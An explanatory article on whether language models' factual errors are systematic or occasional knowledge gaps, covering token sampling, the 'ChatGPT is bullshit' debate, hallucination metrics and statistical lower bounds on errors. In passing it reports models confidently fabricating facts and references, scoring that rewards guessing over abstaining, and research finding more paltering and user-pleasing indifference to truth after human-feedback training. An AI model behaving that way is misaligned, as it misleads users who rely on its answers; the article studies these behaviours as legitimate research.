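# Whether factual errors in language models are systematic or occasional gaps in knowledge

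## How a language model produces a factual statement, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who wrote a song, when a treaty took effect, or what a statute requires. The assistants answer common questions well, but they also state falsehoods, in the same fluent and assured prose they use for true statements. Researchers usually call such a plausible but false output a "hallucination". A plainer term for a false statement about the world presented as true is "factual error".

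In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers disagree about what follows from errors like these. Some take them as evidence that the model never aims at truth, so even its correct answers are incidental. Others think the model is mostly reliable and fails where it lacks a fact. Both views start from the way a model generates text.

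### From a prompt to a sentence

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers sum to one. This is the probability distribution over the next token. The software then draws one token from the distribution, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of single steps:

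p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At zero the software simply takes the top one.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, points out that the statements in this text are not labelled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language. It learns facts because they help it predict text. For example, giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" improves its predictions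 for a great deal of text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in a way that fits it. Post-training uses example dialogues, human ratings and automatic rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. The model can learn to reply "I don't know" at this stage. Post-training changes the probabilities of tokens, but the model still generates text one token at a time. Before the final answer, many recent models also generate intermediate text, usually called thinking, in the same way.

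One prompt ends "Marie Curie was born in". Another ends "Edwin Harcastle, a parish clerk in Kent, was born in". Harcastle is an invented person, and we assume the training text never mentions him. The probabilities below are illustrative, and for simplicity we treat each word as one token.

| Next word for Curie | Probability | Next word for Harcastle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 90% | Canterbury | 9% |
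| Poland | 5% | Maidstone | 7% |
| 1867 | 4% | London | 6% |
| all others | 1% | all others | 78% |

For Curie, nearly all the probability is on words that make the sentence true. It is split among a city, a country and a year because the model assigns probabilities to words, not facts. For Harcastle, the probability is spread thinly over many places. These guesses are far from random, since the model has learned a good deal about where Kentish parish clerks tend to come from, but nothing singles out the right town. Sampling still returns a word, and the resulting sentence, "Edwin Harcastle, a parish clerk in Kent, was born in Canterbury", is as grammatical and confident in tone as the one about Curie. The reader can't see that the model gave Canterbury a probability of only 9%.

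Repeated sampling would show the difference. Ten samples for Curie would give "Warsaw" about nine times, whereas ten for Harcastle would give varied answers, much as the three birthdays did. At temperature zero, the software prints "Canterbury" every time, so a consistent answer doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact. If Harcastle did come from Canterbury, the sentence would be true even though the model had no record of him.

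An assistant can also give a reply such as "I have no reliable information about him". That reply is also a string of tokens with a probability, and how often it appears depends on how far training has raised that probability in cases like Harcastle's.

In the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, factual errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of text, regardless of the order in which it produces the words. They reject the explanation that the errors come from writing one word at a time, where some place or date has to follow once the text reads "was born in". Human speakers, they note, also produce one word at a time.

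### Two views of the same errors

The view that errors are systematic usually starts from what training optimises. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), describes a hallucination as "a prediction error rooted in its core design". On his account, the system extends a pattern, and both a factually correct continuation and a plausible fabrication can extend it well. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that there is "no absolute requirement" for language models to be factual. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues that nothing meaningful separates one output from another, correct answers included, because "there is no algorithm for truth".

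Most of a model's answers may still be correct. Writers usually state Marie Curie's birthplace correctly, so a model that imitates their text faithfully will usually do so too. On this view, however, "Warsaw" is just a likely wording, and it is true because the people who wrote the training text were right. A user who relies on the answer is therefore relying on a system that would have produced a falsehood just as easily if those writers had been wrong.

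People who hold the gap view base it on where errors occur. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a class of hallucination in which a model lacks the knowledge to support an answer but gives one anyway, so repeated attempts produce incompatible results. This description fits the Harcastle example but not the Curie one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models rarely err on country capitals, which appear often in the training text. If the probabilities concentrate on the truth wherever the text gives enough support, people who hold the gap view can reasonably call the model a reliable store of common facts with holes in it.

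*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fact that the model never stored (an empty shelf) from one that it stored but cannot produce when asked (a lost key). Only an empty shelf is strictly a gap in knowledge. You cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which of the two has occurred.

Both sides can accept this account of tokens and sampling, as well as the same error counts, so the dispute is hard to settle by counting. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 everyday questions correctly. A defender of the gap view will say that it knows 99 facts. An opponent will reply that a system indifferent to truth would score the same if it were trained on reliable text. To make progress, one has to ask exactly what would make the errors systematic.

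### Four claims behind the word "systematic"

The word "systematic" covers at least four claims, and a person can hold one of them without the others. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also separates explanations of the causes based on training and scoring, the limits of computation, and human feedback, and notes that they differ in what a remedy could achieve.

One claim is that true and false outputs come from the same process. This is correct for sampling, as the Curie and Harcastle sentences illustrate. But the computation that produces the probabilities might still differ in some regular way between retrieving a stored fact and filling in a likely town. Measurements of a model's internal state could show such a difference if they predicted which answers would be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger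 models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. Such evidence would weaken the step from "same process" to "same standing". It would leave open whether a shared process settles an answer's standing at all, a philosophical question with its own literature.

A stronger-sounding claim is that some errors are unavoidable. Supporting it requires a mathematical proof and a check that the proof's assumptions hold for real systems. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model, which applies even when every sentence of the training text is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises a 2024 paper in which Xu and colleagues prove that no language model can match every computable truth on every input. Their proof establishes that failures exist, but not how often users will meet them. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model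 can abstain. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything, for example, never states a falsehood. OpenAI's position is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns a base model that closely imitates its training text, whereas OpenAI is describing a finished assistant.

Errors may also be systematic in the sense that someone can predict which questions a model will get wrong. Calderon and colleagues use the word this way when they report that failures to recall stored facts fall disproportionately on rarely mentioned facts and on reversed questions. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If errors rise as facts become rarer in the training text, that roughly fits the gap view. But if the same model gets the same fact right in one phrasing and wrong in another, a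 missing fact cannot be the explanation.

Finally, the claim may be that training rewards guessing. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI notes that a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure in post-training, where human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Researchers can test this claim by changing what scoring and training reward and checking whether wrong answers turn into abstentions. If they do, the errors were both systematic and curable, although the word "systematic" tends to suggest that they can't be cured.

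Only one of the four claims, that the same process produces correct and incorrect answers, bears directly on the thesis that correct answers are incidental. A defender of the gap view can accept the other three: that some gaps are unavoidable, that they cluster on obscure facts, and that training encourages models to answer confidently despite them. Evidence for those three claims alone therefore does not settle whether correct answers are incidental.

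### Accuracy, abstention, hallucination rate and calibration

Much of the evidence comes from testing models on questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. An abstention is a response that gives no answer, either by stating "I don't know" or by requesting more information.

The term "hallucination rate" is more confusing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, defines it as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer states something false instead of declining. The share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly is best called the error rate. The following cases, each out of 100 questions, show how much the two rates can differ.

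| Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 100% |

The models in the top two rows answer equally many questions correctly and differ only in how often they decline. A high reported hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes many errors. The model in the bottom row answers only one question in twenty incorrectly, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines.

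Organisations define "rate of hallucination" differently. OpenAI uses the phrase for wrong answers as a share of all questions. On its figures, the rate for an older model, o4-mini, is 75%, while the Artificial Analysis formula would give about 99%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, gives the full formula, in which the denominator also includes partly correct answers. One question in the test asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8; "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain of the value as not attempted.

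Two features of such tests limit what their scores show about everyday use. Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only when confident, and a different instruction could change how often the models abstain. The researchers also selected difficult questions by trying them on leading models. A model could therefore score low on their list and still be highly accurate on the questions that most people ask, so "mostly reliable" has a definite meaning only when the questions are specified.

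A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be a number the model states in words or a probability computed from its tokens. If a calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of many answers, about 70% of them are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain.

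A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone tell which days will be wet. A well-calibrated model can also make many false statements. Suppose the 9% for Canterbury is well calibrated, so that about nine in a hundred people like Harcastle come from there. A model that names Canterbury for all of them will be wrong about 91 times in a hundred, even though its probabilities are well calibrated. Calibration reduces the number of false statements only if the model declines to answer when the probabilities are low.

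## The argument that true and false answers come from the same process

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow make the best-known case for treating a language model's correct answers as incidental. "Bullshit" is a technical term from philosophy. They argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT isn't designed to report facts at all, so its falsehoods aren't lapses in a system that normally does, and they extend the argument to its competitors.

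### Frankfurt's notion of bullshit

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the term in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead someone away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether the words are true. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. Some of the student's sentences may well be true, but the student didn't choose them for that reason. Bullshit can therefore be true, and the argument about language models depends on this.

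Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters hide the fact that the truth of their statements is "of no central interest" to them. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reprints the passage. But some of Frankfurt's own examples don't involve this kind of deception. When Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, was ill, she told him that she felt like a run-over dog. She almost certainly wasn't trying to mislead him about how much she knew about such dogs.

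Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, without that intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit but more tentative about hard bullshit, which would require the program to have something like intentions.

### The steps of the argument

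The argument for soft bullshit has four steps:

1. Developers build a language model to produce text that resembles human writing, by estimating which words are likely to come next.
2. Likely text need not be true, and nothing in the process checks whether it is.
3. A false output is "not an unusual or deviant form of the process", since the very same process also produces the true ones.
4. A system that works in this way is indifferent to the truth of its outputs, and statements produced with such indifference are bullshit.

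Hicks and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it's right" and that people "should be wary of relying upon any of these outputs".

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it trivially has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text. The first case might seem to make a rock a bullshitter too. The paper replies that a rock doesn't produce meaningful sentences, whereas developers designed ChatGPT to produce sentences that readers will take as statements of fact.

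Hicks and colleagues base their case for hard bullshit on function. Developers refined ChatGPT through a process much like artificial selection, and many philosophers think selection can give a thing a function, as it gives the heart the function of pumping blood. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker. If that function counts as an intention, it is an intention to pass for someone with beliefs and purposes. They add that people who think ChatGPT is trying to convey truth will predict its behaviour badly, and would foresee its mistakes better if they thought of it as a bullshitter. Evidence about errors could test this last claim.

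The argument is compatible with a fairly accurate model. If human writers are right more often than chance, true sentences will be more likely than false ones, and a program that imitates those writers will also be right more often than chance. Human bullshitters often include some truth too, because it makes them more convincing. Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT sometimes tracks the truth, but only "indirectly, and incidentally".

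This is also why they reject the word "hallucination" for ChatGPT's errors. A person who hallucinates has an abnormal perceptual experience, and language models don't perceive anything. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, their popular version of the argument in Scientific American, uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. His eyesight is normally reliable because it is connected to the world, and on this occasion it fails. They say that ChatGPT has no comparable connection that could fail.

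The technology journalist Benj Edwards had suggested "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". In psychology, people confabulate when their brain fills a gap in memory with something plausible, without any intention to deceive. Applied to chatbots, this is very close to the view that errors are occasional gaps in knowledge. Hicks and colleagues object that the word implies something exceptional happens only when the output is false. In their view, the model is predicting the next token whether or not there is a gap.

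### Earlier and popular versions

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Situating Search* (2022), a paper about using language models in place of search engines. They wrote that no part of these models is designed to handle arithmetic or reasoning about time. When a model gets such a question right, they argued, it has "happened to synthesize relevant strings" from its training data. In their view, the models make things up because they manipulate the form of language and have no underlying set of information to express.

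Shah and Bender published this argument about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their examples concern much weaker systems than today's. Their explanation of correct answers is also an empirical claim. If a model only recombined strings it had seen, it should fail on sums too long or unusual to appear in any text. We can't establish the claim from a model's design alone, because training on prediction might produce a procedure for addition if that improves the predictions.

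Popular versions of the argument are shorter. Glessmer's (2024) blog post recommending the Glasgow paper, *according to hicks et al 2004 chatgpt is bullshit*, summarises its argument as the claim that chatbots are "ALWAYS bullshitting", whether or not an output is right. Others say that chatbots make everything up. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI’s Bullshit* adds that AI systems work as intended even when their results are inaccurate.

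When a language model gives a false birthplace, it is working "as intended" only in the sense that its sampling software runs as the programmers meant it to. The companies that sell chat assistants don't intend them to give false birthplaces, and they treat such answers as failures. A car with badly designed brakes also works as built. That is a reason to criticise the design, but it doesn't show that the designers didn't care whether the car could stop.

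### From a shared process to an equal error rate

Hicks and colleagues are right that the software samples true and false answers in the same way. Their advice to be wary of every output needs something more, because a single process can be very reliable on some questions and hopeless on others. For a given question *q*, the chance of a false answer is

e(q) = 1 − Σ p(a | q)

where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and the sum covers all the true answers. In the earlier example, e(q) is at most 1% for Marie Curie's birthplace. For the invented clerk Edwin Harcastle, assuming he came from Canterbury, it is 91%. The sampling rule is identical, and the error rates differ by a factor of at least 91.

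"Same process" implies "equally unreliable" only if e(q) is about the same for all questions. Hicks and colleagues don't argue that it is, and their concession counts against it. If likely text tends to be true because human writers tend to be right, it should be true most often where the writers agree and know the subject. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, makes this point with the capital of France, which the training text gives as Paris far more often than as Berlin.

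Errors can be a normal product of a process that usually works. A calculator that keeps eight digits may return 0.9999999 for one third times three, and it uses the same circuits to return 4 for two plus two. Nobody doubts the 4 because of the other result. Human vision is a closer parallel to the Macbeth example. The visual processing that makes two equal lines look unequal in an optical illusion also lets people judge most lengths well.

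A defender might instead use a weaker premise, that readers can't tell which answers are risky. Suppose someone asks 100 questions, of which 90 are like the Curie question, with a 1% chance of error, and 10 are like the Harcastle question, with a 91% chance. The model will give about ten false answers (0.9 from the easy questions and 9.1 from the hard ones). A reader who can't tell the two kinds of question apart should have about 90% confidence in each answer, including "Warsaw", so it is reasonable for that reader to be somewhat wary of every output.

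But this wariness comes from not knowing which answers are likely to be wrong, and it shrinks as the reader learns to tell which ones are. A reader who recognises Curie as famous and Harcastle as obscure can rely on the 90 answers and check the other ten, even though the process that produced all the answers hasn't changed.

Supporters of the bullshit view have themselves reported errors that depend on the question. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* describes asking three versions of ChatGPT for the standard academic references on a technical topic and receiving plausible but untrue references. The same prompts produced quite similar fabrications from Llama 3, Claude and Gemini. A few prompts tried on models from 2024 can't establish an error rate, but if one request causes errors in systems from several companies, the request itself has something to do with the failure.

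The objection to "confabulation" also assumes too much. A model samples every answer in the same way, but it may compute the probabilities differently when it recalls a fact than when it guesses. Next-token prediction could therefore involve filling a gap in some cases and not in others.

### Whether training is indifferent to truth

The pretraining objective has no term for truth. However, a designer's objective doesn't fully determine what the trained system does, and developers continue to train assistants after pretraining.

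In the Glasgow paper, the model learns from next-word prediction with relatively little human input. The Scientific American version adds human trainers, who judge whether the outputs are "sensible speech". In both descriptions, developers do not select directly for accuracy. Hicks and colleagues derive ChatGPT's function from what it was selected for. By that account, if developers rewarded correct answers in post-training, or chose between versions of a model by their scores on factual questions, giving correct answers would be part of the model's function, alongside sounding human.

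David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised a related objection in a 2025 reply. According to Wyatt's lecture slides on the debate, *Output first*, they point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Hicks and colleagues had already allowed for indirect tracking, and the disagreement is over the word "incidentally". If developers reward a model for being right, its general tendency to be right is not accidental, though a particular correct answer could still be.

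The usual test scores treat a wrong answer and an abstention alike. A developer who selects models by these scores rewards true answers but does nothing to discourage false ones. This selection isn't indifferent to truth, but it doesn't produce models that abstain when unsure, as an honest speaker would.

Other forms of post-training may make models more indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025), which defends the indifference charge, argues that training on human ratings rewards models more for satisfying users than for answering factually. It calls the result a "politeness engine" that sounds sincere but is not constrained by truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some quantitative support. It introduces a "Bullshit Index", which measures a model's indifference to truth, and reports that indifference is greater after training on human feedback. It also reports more frequent and more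 harmful paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, after such training.

These results count against the idea that post-training always brings a model closer to the truth. They also fit poorly with the original argument. If indifference to truth follows from next-token prediction, it should be complete before any human rates an answer, and later training shouldn't be able to increase it. If one kind of training can increase indifference, another might reduce it. Paltering is misleading people with true statements, so more of it doesn't mean more factual errors.

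In the magazine article *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Andrew Routledge (2025), a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, compares a language model with a compass to explain how it can track truth. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. Routledge says that how well this works depends on the training data and the fine-tuning.

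The comparison helps show why an indirect method can still be reliable. It also suggests where to expect errors. The angle between magnetic and geographic north varies from place to place, and navigators use charts to correct for it. Likely text and true text also differ more on some subjects than on others, but someone reading a chatbot's answer has no chart showing how much.

### Whether a program can be indifferent at all

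Other replies question the wording of the charge. Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, doubts that soft bullshit applies to a program without mental states. Hicks and colleagues treat indifference as the mere absence of an attitude to truth. Fisher accepts this reading, though one could object that indifference is itself an attitude, and raises a further problem. A bullshitter has to say something, and on the standard view, saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If a language model also lacks intentions, calling it a bullshitter may be a category error.

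Fisher's solution is to define "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning minds. The term means answering a request for facts with a statement that has not been assessed for truth or falsity. A model that simply generates the next word meets this definition, as far as anyone knew in 2024. A model that checks its draft against outside sources does not, even if the sources are poor and the answer is false, because its process takes some account of truth.

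Fisher illustrates the difference with a question about John Major, the former British prime minister. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time he fell in a pond, which she had no reason to believe had happened. It gave a detailed story set in the summer of 1992 that included photographers. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an event. Fisher first thought ChatGPT had begun to check its outputs, but she adds that other users could still get false accounts with similar prompts. The episode therefore shows what a safeguard might do, but not that OpenAI had installed one.

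In the Glasgow paper, Hicks and colleagues partly answer the proposal about outside sources. They argue that a model connected to a database still produces convincing text, with the database's reply as one more input, and that it may send the wrong query or misread the result. They cite 2023 tests in which a link to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha brought only moderate improvement. Those tests show that early attempts at checking worked badly, but not that checked and unchecked answers have the same standing.

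Fisher's definition also separates bullshitting from unreliability, so a user can't infer how often a model errs from the fact that it bullshits in this sense. An unchecked "Paris" counts as mindless bullshit even though it is almost certain to be right, while a false answer copied from a bad encyclopaedia doesn't count.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) object more broadly in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*. They argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their mistakes. Gunkel and Coghlan make a similar objection to the comparison with people. A human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, and it is doubtful that a language model could. If these critics are right, "bullshit" is the wrong word for what chatbots produce, but one can still ask whether a process with no concern for truth gives true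 answers dependably.

Routledge's fuller reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), appeared in the journal that had published the Glasgow paper. In it, he argues that the earlier responses, including those of Fisher and of Gunkel and Coghlan, either miss the argument or address only part of it. In the magazine article, he objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting, and Routledge says that chatbots likewise have no motive that threatens the truth.

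This works against a loose definition of bullshit as any speech indifferent to truth, but less well against Fisher's, which covers only answers to requests for facts. Chatbots, unlike actors on stage, get such requests, and people may act on the answers whether or not there was a motive behind them.

Gunkel and Coghlan would judge the outputs themselves instead of the process. Wyatt develops this suggestion with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Both outputs are bullshit on the Glasgow account. Wyatt argues that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit only if it fails to further the inquiry's aims, so he counts the list as bullshit but not the review. He allows that a more sophisticated account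 of the process might also separate the two cases.

Judging a model's outputs alone ignores how it produced them. When a model guesses that Harcastle was born in Canterbury, the statement counts as bullshit if he came from Maidstone but as a useful contribution if the guess happens to be right. Hicks and colleagues are right that a careful user should worry about what these two answers have in common.

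Wyatt distinguishes *bullshitting* from bullshit. An entity is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles from 2000 to 2025 and taught always to answer. This model is disposed to produce bullshit if asked for the birth date of Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson. A model trained on extensive material about early American history, and taught to answer only when it has the information, is not. By this definition, a model is bullshitting when it guesses the birthplaces of obscure clerks, because most of its guesses are wrong, but not when it names national capitals. Deciding which kinds of question the charge applies to therefore requires error rates for each kind.

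## Why learning from text leaves some errors

Statistics partly explains how error rates differ between kinds of question. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model that imitates its training text closely enough must state falsehoods about certain facts, even if the text contains no errors.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Examples are a person's birthday and the paper's made-up case of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. "572 is less than 120,523" isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

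The sandwich sentence also shows that good prediction, which pretraining rewards, can still produce false statements. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But a program that writes whole sentences of this kind, with a name, a place and a day, will produce mostly falsehoods, even though each one resembles something people write.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

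Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them true. Some celebrities' birthdays appear thousands of times, but 20 million of the statements are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. A singleton might come from an obituary, for example. If someone collected more text from the same sources, what fraction of its birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the first text?

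Alan Turing devised an estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, for the probability that the next statement from the same sources gives a birthday the text lacks. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The estimate is the share of statements that are singletons, here about 20%. If one statement is removed at random, the remaining text lacks its birthday only if the statement was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The next statement should give a new birthday about as often.

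If a model learns from this text and imitates it well, about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will be about people whose birthdays it never saw, because that is how often such statements occur in the language it imitates. It can only guess these dates, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. About 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

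A model could memorise all 20 million singletons perfectly and still make these errors, because the number of singletons only indicates how many more people the text leaves out.

### The price of avoiding the errors

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only the birthdays it has seen. Kalai and Vempala rule this out by requiring the model to be calibrated, which here means that if it generates each of a group of statements with probability *z*, their average frequency in real text should also be *z*. Calibration usually refers instead to a model's confidence in its answers. A model that repeats only the birthdays it has seen gives zero probability to the rest, which make up 20% of real birthday statements, so it is miscalibrated by about 20 percentage points.

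The simplest version of their bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last term allows for chance in the sample and is tiny for large collections. The term before it allows for guesses that happen to be true. For academic references it is negligible, because invented combinations of author, title and year vastly outnumber the real ones. For birthdays, there are only 364 falsehoods to each truth, and the term comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points. That is far more than the 20 points from which it is subtracted, so this version guarantees nothing about birthdays. A later bound closes that hole.

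Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a person eats the same lunch every day, the second assumption fails, and a language model that learns the habit will make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the minimum error rate might be lower for real text, which is messier than they assume.

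Under the stated assumptions, the bound can't be much higher, because a simple program can memorise the facts it has seen and guess unseen ones at the estimated rate. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of falsehoods is no higher than the singleton share.

### From writing statements to judging them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended this work to cover prompts, abstentions and other kinds of error. They start from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

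They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of it consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half of plausible falsehoods picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be turned into a judge for this test. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and counts the statement as "judged valid" if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

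err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, err_iiv is the share of the test that it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. When the model answers prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false ones.

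The factor of two follows from the two ways of failing the test. Suppose the model classifies a falsehood as valid. Then it must generate that falsehood with probability above 1/|E|. Falsehoods make up half of the test, so this one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.

The model may also judge a truth invalid because it gives that truth too little probability. If such truths make up 20% of the training text, they make up 10% of the test, and a calibrated model must also put about 20% of its output below the threshold. Truths can account for very little of that output, since there are only |V| of them and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is falsehoods, whose share of the model's output is again nearly twice the test error. The two correction terms are |V|/|E|, the most that truths can contribute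 below the threshold, and δ, the amount by which the model's share of output there may differ from the text's.

In the birthday example, suppose people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The model always answers 80% of the questions correctly, and for the other 20% it gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date for these people, including the correct ones. The correct dates make up half of the test items about these people, so the model fails 10% of the whole test. Its δ is zero. The lower bound on its error rate is therefore 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and its true error rate is 19.9%.

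If the model replied "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer, it would make no errors. But the training text in the example always gives a date, so δ would rise to 20% and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem allows this error-free model because the model no longer imitates the text. A base model abstains about as often as the writers it learned from, and people who don't know someone's birthday seldom write that they don't.

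Pretraining should leave δ small, because it trains the model to minimise its loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss under this scaling equals δ in size, so δ must be zero at a minimum. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 fit this account, showing good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But as Kalai and Vempala note, the plots come from a multiple-choice test and don't measure how often the model generates statements.

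For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't depend on what a particular model has memorised. With at least 99% probability, for any method of training,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any prompt. The 2 stands for the two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". For the 100 million birthday statements, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, before subtracting δ. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the range is narrow. With only a million statements, the third term alone would be about 12 percentage points.

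### Errors that the statistics don't explain

Fabricated academic references are among the best-known errors of language models, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for them. Authors list their papers on CVs, universities put them on web pages and several competing indexes cover them, so few references appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them, since the same parameters must also hold many other facts. They also see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

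The reduction to judging statements covers some errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A model may be unable to represent a pattern that is present in the text. Older trigram models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". Given equal numbers of prompts about men and women, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a model that reads the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation.

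Kalai and colleagues see a similar problem in letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its thinking, counts letters reliably. If the two models learned from similar text, the difference lies in how they handle the question.

The bounds are also averages that assume questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when real questions differ from that text. But the effect depends on how they differ, since people who ask mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

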